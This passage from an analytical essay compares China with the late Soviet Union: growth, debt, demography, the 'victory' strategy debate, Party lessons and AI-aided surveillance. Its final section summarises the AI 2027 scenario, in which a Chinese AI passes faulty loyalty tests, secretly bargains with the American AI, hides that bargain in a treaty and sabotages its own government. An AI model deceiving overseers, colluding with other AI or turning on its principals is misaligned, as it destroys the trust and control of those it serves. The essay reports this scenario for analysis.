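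Davidson's worry about copying also still holds. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. China also has dozens of strong AI developers (Gul 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*), so holding back one or two would not be enough. China may also be good at putting AI to use. Zhou (2026) reports in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* that the survey's findings on China's AI in the physical world were impressive, which would count against Ding's view that China is poor at spreading technology.

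America could therefore gain a lead over China as large as the one it had over the Soviet Union, but it would be hard to keep. A hundredfold lead would require both explosive growth and a blockade that nobody has attempted. China's economy has also been growing faster than America's, at an official rate of about 5 per cent a year recently, compared with 2 to 3 per cent. On those figures, AI would have to add three or four percentage points to American growth, and nothing to China's, before China began to fall behind as quickly as the Soviet Union did.

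## Whether China shares the Soviet Union's weaknesses

Some American strategists hope that China, despite its growth, will lose to the United States as the Soviet Union did. They think steady pressure made Soviet leaders doubt their system and could do the same to China's leaders, even though China is much richer than the Soviet Union was. Whether pressure can do this depends on how many of the Soviet Union's weaknesses China shares and what its leaders have done about them.

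### What victory over China would mean

Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher make the fullest case for seeking victory over China in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024). Victory, as they describe it, has two parts. First, China's rulers would give up trying to defeat the United States and its friends in a hot or cold war, which amounts to retrenchment. Second, Chinese people, including the elite, would begin to look for a form of government that did not depend on repression. This points to the end of Party rule, though they reject forcible regime change, subversion and war.

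They call their programme "rearm, reduce, recruit". The United States would raise defence spending from about 3 per cent of output to 4 or 5 per cent, and spend another $20 billion a year for five years on deterring an attack on Taiwan. It would raise tariffs on Chinese goods, stop investment and technology from reaching companies that help China's army, and build a trading coalition of friendly countries. It would also help Chinese citizens get round the censorship system known as the Great Firewall.

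Pottinger and Gallagher expect their plan to work the way they think Reagan's policy did, by convincing the rival's leaders that they will lose and so making them doubt their whole system. They would put off serious negotiation until China has a less hostile leader than Xi Jinping, who has been in power since 2012. AI has little part in the plan beyond the existing export controls on advanced chips, which they want to copy in other fields.

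Other admirers of Reagan have a more limited goal. H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, recommends similar pressure in *Look To the Reagan Administration for the Answer To the China Challenge*, but says the goal "should be different". He wants to persuade Chinese leaders that they can satisfy enough of their ambitions without trampling on other countries or their own people's rights. In *The China 'End State' Question*, the former State Department official David Feith calls a 1991-style goal provocative and very hard to reach. He prefers to limit what China can do, whoever governs it. Feith borrows a comparison that Pottinger made in 2023, a year before Pottinger sought a more ambitious goal, that nobody can turn a shark into a dolphin but a shark will respect a cage.

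ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* collects the main replies to Pottinger and Gallagher. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, thinks that openly seeking the end of Party rule would make the rivalry a fight for survival for China's leaders, giving them little reason to hold back. He adds that the Party's fall might not help, since Soviet rule in Russia eventually gave way to Putin's. In *The Perils of Estrangement*, Jessica Chen Weiss and James Steinberg call victory an illusory goal. They expect American hostility to strengthen China's leadership at home by stirring up nationalism, as it seems to have done in Cuba.

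Pottinger and Gallagher cite Richard Pipes, who wrote in 1984 that the Soviet regime would become less aggressive only through failure and worry about its ability to govern. The Soviet retreat after 1986 fits his prediction. But weakness does not make every communist government less dangerous. Soviet leaders were also losing ground in 1983, when they were most frightened, and North Korea became more dangerous as it fell further behind.

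ChinaTalk suggests that if time favours the United States, Americans could stop talking about regime change and let their advantage grow. This is closer to the Soviet precedent as the AI argument uses it, but China's size makes it doubtful that time favours the United States. Boot cites the journalist Fareed Zakaria's figures, in which the Soviet economy produced about 7.5 per cent of world output at its peak and China's now produces about 20 per cent. The Soviet figure looks too low. Maddison's estimate of the Soviet economy implies a share of 9 to 11 per cent, if the United States produced between a fifth and a quarter of world output. China's share is still about twice that of the rival Reagan faced.

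### The two states compared

The table compares the late Soviet Union with China in the mid-2020s. Many of the figures are rough, and the two debt figures measure different things.

| Feature | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Output relative to the United States | 55–58 per cent (CIA) | About 64 per cent at market exchange rates, 130 per cent adjusted for prices |
| Defence burden | 15–20 per cent of output | 1.3 per cent officially, about 2 per cent by common outside estimates |
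| Share of world goods exports | About 5 per cent, roughly half to communist countries | About 15 per cent |
| Share of world manufacturing | About 15 per cent | Nearly 30 per cent |
| Allies | Six in the Warsaw Pact, with large garrisons; aid of about 2 per cent of output | One treaty ally, North Korea, with no garrison |
| Largest nationality | Russians, 51 per cent | Han Chinese, 91 per cent |
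| Structure | Fifteen national republics with a right to secede | Unitary state; autonomous regions with no right to secede |
| Debt | Government's internal debt 20 per cent of output in 1986, 55 per cent in 1990 | Government, company and household debt together about 300 per cent of output |
| Population | Growing; more than two children per woman | Shrinking since 2022; about one child per woman |
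| Advanced technology | Copies of IBM computers about eight years late | AI models about seven months behind on average |

Doshi notes that China is the first American competitor in a century to pass 60 per cent of American output. This figure understates the contrast with the Soviet Union, because he uses market exchange rates, while the CIA's estimates of Soviet output adjusted for differences in prices.

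The difference in size matters most for an arms race. If the United States raised its military spending to 5 per cent of output, as Pottinger and Gallagher would like, China would need to spend 7.8 per cent of its own output to match it at market exchange rates, but only 3.8 per cent after adjusting for price differences. The second figure is the better guide, because China pays its soldiers and buys most of its weapons at home. Either would be a big increase, but still far below what the Soviet Union spent for decades.

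Economic pressure would also work differently against China. The Soviet Union sold the West mostly oil and gas and could do little to retaliate against an embargo, whereas China makes goods that other countries cannot easily replace. In 2025 the United States sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods. Chinese exports to the United States fell by about a fifth, yet China's total trade surplus rose to a record of roughly $1.2 trillion. That October China announced tight controls on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars and missiles, and within weeks the two governments had agreed to a trade truce. This single episode suggests that each country can hurt the other economically.

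China also has no empire to give up. Pottinger and Gallagher accuse it of underwriting Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela, but the support they describe for Russia includes buying large amounts of oil, which China needs. Moscow got much worse terms in trade with its allies.

China is also much less likely to break up. It has about 125 million people from ethnic minorities, and it has suppressed unrest in Xinjiang by detaining perhaps a million of them. But those minorities have no republics like those that left the Soviet Union, and the Han majority has no equivalent of the Russian republic through which it could rebel against the central government.

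The technological comparison is less one-sided, since China still relies on foreign machines to make the most advanced chips. But China's lag in AI is a matter of months, much shorter than the Soviet lag in computers. CNAS (2019) warned that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union never did. In *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026), David Lin describes brutal competition among Chinese AI companies, which Soviet microelectronics lacked. By Frey's argument, this competition means China has avoided the main Soviet mistake.

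### Slow growth, ageing and one-man rule

The case for a resemblance is stronger in the trends. Chinese growth averaged about 10 per cent a year in the 2000s and has since halved, as Soviet growth did between 1975 and 1980, though over a longer period. Both countries relied heavily on investment, which took 27 per cent of Soviet output by 1969 and still takes about 40 per cent of China's. At that rate of investment, each extra yuan of annual output cost China about 4 yuan of investment when the economy grew by 10 per cent, and costs about 8 at 5 per cent growth. Rhodium Group has put growth in 2024 at only 2.4 to 2.8 per cent, about half the official rate, which would raise the cost to 14 to 17 yuan.

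If Rhodium Group is right, China has already stopped gaining on the United States, and even a modest boost to the American economy from AI could start to widen the gap. That would put China roughly where the Soviet Union was in the mid-1970s, more than a decade before Moscow began its large cuts.

China has a worse demographic problem than any the Soviet Union had. At one child per woman, each generation is about half the size of the one before. More than a fifth of Chinese people are already 60 or older, and fewer workers will have to support them. AI and robots could help, because they may replace workers far better than Soviet machines did. Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

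China's debts are less likely than the Soviet Union's to cause a sudden crisis, although they look alarming next to the Soviet figures. China borrows mainly from its own savers through state-controlled banks, whereas Moscow came to rely on foreign lenders. Most Chinese prices are also free to move, and the country holds more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves. The more likely danger is a long period of weak growth, like Japan's after 1990.

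China most closely resembles the Soviet Union in its politics. Xi turned 73 in 2026. He had the limit on presidential terms removed in 2018, took a third term as Party leader in 2022 and has no obvious successor. The men who chose Gorbachev did not know what he would do as leader. If leadership explains regime collapse better than decline does, an uncertain succession in a system with one dominant leader matters more than a percentage point or two of economic growth. *The Longer Telegram*, an anonymous paper published by the Atlantic Council in 2021, draws a similar conclusion and recommends that American strategy concentrate on Xi and his inner circle.

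But the concentration of power that would let a Chinese Gorbachev transform the system also makes it harder for one to rise. Ambitious officials in Beijing know how Gorbachev's career ended and what the Party thinks of him.

### What the Chinese Communist Party learned

Chinese officials and scholars began studying the Soviet collapse almost as soon as it happened. The political scientist David Shambaugh, who examined their work in *China's Communist Party* (2008), found that they blamed many causes, including a stagnant economy, a rigid party, excessive military spending and Gorbachev's mistakes. For a time the Party concluded that it had to keep adapting, but under Xi it has put more weight on discipline and belief.

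Xi set out this view soon after taking over. In a leaked speech to officials in Guangdong in December 2012, he said that the Soviet Party's ideals had wavered. ChinaTalk quotes his complaint that one quiet word from Gorbachev was enough to dissolve a great party, and that in the end "nobody was a real man". In January 2013 he told the Central Committee that capitalism would inevitably perish, but only after a long historical process. The Party did not publish that speech until 2019, and Feith reads it as a plan for America's demise. Xi was also warning his own officials, some of whom, he said, thought communism was an illusion.

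In the January speech, Xi blamed the Soviet collapse partly on "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its right to rule. He argued that once Soviet citizens had rejected Lenin and Stalin, the Soviet party's organisations became almost useless. This is close to Malia's explanation of the collapse, though Xi draws the opposite lesson. In 2013 a secret Party circular, known as Document No. 9, listed historical nihilism among seven dangerous ideas, along with constitutional democracy and a free press. Since 2021 people who slander national heroes have risked up to three years in prison, and the internet regulator has run a hotline for reporting offenders.

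The other main lesson concerned the army. Xi said in Guangdong that the Soviet Party was left disarmed because it had let the army become independent. In China the armed forces serve the Party, not the state, and since 2018 the paramilitary police have answered only to the military commission that Xi chairs. By early 2026 he had removed or placed under investigation five of the six generals who joined him on that commission in 2022. A purge this thorough shows how much control he has, but it also suggests that he does not trust the army.

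Xi's account of the Soviet collapse is only half right. Some Soviet leaders did resist in August 1991, and they had tanks, but they failed because Gorbachev's reforms had already given officers a rival government to obey. Xi's policies also guard against this. China has no competitive elections and no rival leader with his own office, as Yeltsin had, and its censors stop people from learning how many others share their complaints.

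The drawback of these precautions is that a leader who punishes doubt hears less about what is going wrong, and Dimitrov's work suggests that communist regimes survive partly by adapting. Xi may have reduced the chance of a reformer like Gorbachev while increasing the chance of stagnation like that under Brezhnev.

### Whether Beijing sees the AI race as a trap

Many Chinese analysts also concluded that an arms race had drained the Soviet Union, and China has kept its defence burden low for decades. A cautious Chinese leader might therefore see the American AI boom the way Soviet officials could have seen SDI, as a contest that the richer side had chosen and the poorer side would be wise to avoid.

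Some Chinese experts doubt that the American AI race is worth running. Di Dongsheng, a political economist, argues in *China's AI Strategy* that Americans pursue the "singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, as if it were divine enlightenment. He wants China to spread cheap AI through the rest of the world, and compares this to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. Li Zheng, writing in the Chinese newspaper *Huanqiu* about Stargate, the planned $500 billion American data-centre project, argues that AI differs from nuclear and space technology because scale may not secure the lead.

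In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) cites a Chinese university expert who says that interest in AGI exists but does not drive Party policy. Hundreds of smaller companies are instead competing to sell products that are useful now, especially in robotics. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus partly to the constraints on Chinese industry, so a shortage of chips may explain it as much as strategic wisdom does.

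These arguments suggest that Washington may be wasting its money, not that it has set a trap. China has also reacted strongly to American progress. According to a paper for the Hoover Institution, the 2016 victory of Google's AlphaGo at the board game Go helped persuade Beijing to back AI, and an American plan to regain military superiority through autonomous weapons spurred the Chinese army to develop its own. *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, said in September 2026 that China would never allow any country to achieve "AI dominance". The same month, Liang (2026) asked in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in a state magazine, whether the two powers could compete without seeking domination.

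Beijing is probably trying to stay close to the leader in AI without paying to be first. This is a sensible way to avoid the Soviet Union's mistake if AI improves steadily, but it would be a serious error if a short lead could become permanent.

### AI as an aid to authoritarian rule

AI could affect the Party's hold on power directly, most obviously through surveillance, whatever it does to relative growth. In Kuran's model, the police can only guess at people's thresholds for joining a protest. Software that analysed messages, movements and purchases could help them guess better. In his example of a protest that grows to nine people, detaining the one person with a threshold of 10 per cent would stop it at a single participant. Automation would matter because the police would have to find a great many such people in a country of 1.4 billion.

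There is some evidence that surveillance reduces unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues compared records of Chinese unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. Local governments bought more of it after protests, and places that bought more had less unrest afterwards. The study covers ordinary local protests, not a national crisis. In November 2022, demonstrations against pandemic lockdowns spread to many cities despite the cameras, and some people in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. The police used phone data to track down participants, and the government dropped the lockdowns within weeks.

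AI might also solve the problem that defeated the Soviet coup plotters, whose own officers hesitated to attack. A government with armed drones and automated monitoring of its own officials would depend on fewer people. It could also catch an official stealing state assets before colleagues decided that everyone was deserting.

AI is less likely to rescue central planning. Faster computers can do more of the planners' calculations, but a plan based on false reports from a steel mill will still be wrong. The Philadelphia think tank FPRI (2025) sees the same weakness in China's army. It argues that subordinates tailor intelligence to what Xi expects to hear, and that overreliance on AI could add to his false confidence before a war over Taiwan. If so, AI could make the Party more secure at home but also more likely to start a war.

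An American boom might not shame the Party, even if it gave Americans a visibly better life. American income per head is already about three times China's after adjusting for prices, and the Party has survived larger gaps. If American incomes grew three percentage points a year faster than Chinese incomes for twenty years, the ratio would rise to between five and six, and Chinese travellers and students would notice. But Chinese incomes would probably still be rising too, and in 1989 rising incomes seem to have mattered more than the size of the gap.

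Who gets the money also matters. An AI boom that threw millions of Americans out of work would hurt democracy's reputation, as the Depression hurt capitalism's. Chinese workers could also lose jobs to AI, which may be the greater danger for a party that promises rising incomes. The expert Kulacki quotes says the Chinese government is very concerned about AI's social and political effects.

For the next several years, AI seems more likely to strengthen the Party's control than to weaken it through unfavorable comparisons with other countries. The main exception would be AI that the Party could not control.

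### The end of Party rule in *AI 2027*

That exception is central to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. It has two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, Americans slow down long enough to make their AI safe, and communist rule in China ends around 2030 without a war. The second ending gets there as follows:

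1. The American government puts the computing power of the country's leading AI companies under one fictional company, OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 per cent, against 10 per cent for its Chinese rival, DeepCent.
2. OpenBrain gives up its lead to build AI that reliably shares its makers' goals, then uses its extra computing power to pull ahead again. DeepCent dares not slow down and adopts a quick safety method that fails.
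3. China's leaders come to trust their AI and build it into the army and government. American diplomats warn them that it is probably disloyal, but Chinese tests wrongly clear it.
4. In July 2028 the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government in return for a share of the resources of outer space. The two AIs design a public peace treaty whose enforcement system also enforces their private bargain.
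5. Pro-democracy protests spread through China. The Party's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup supported by drones leads to elections.

The American economy grows explosively in this scenario, but the Party falls because it has handed its means of repression to an AI that changes sides. The scenario therefore gives little support to the idea that America could win by outgrowing China. As in August 1991, the government gives orders and its forces do not carry them out. But Soviet officers had their own reasons to hesitate, whereas here an AI has made a deal with a foreign power to betray its government.

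Peace also depends on luck. Before the treaty, China makes vague nuclear threats and considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. The American president nevertheless chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose", hoping that China will not fight and that the two sides can strike a deal if it does. The name echoes Reagan, who Boot reports described his theory of the Cold War that way in 1977 to his future adviser Richard Allen. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that superintelligence might make bloodless regime change possible, so a country about to come second would have a strong incentive to do something drastic first.

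*AI 2027* calls the scenario a forecast, not a recommendation, and says that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily people can make AI safe. The ending also requires the American effort to succeed where the Chinese one fails, and Chinese leaders to ignore a warning that turns out to be true. Those leaders could avoid this particular fate by keeping people in charge of the police and the army. But people can refuse to shoot, which is the weakness Xi saw in the Soviet Union and the reason AI might tempt him.
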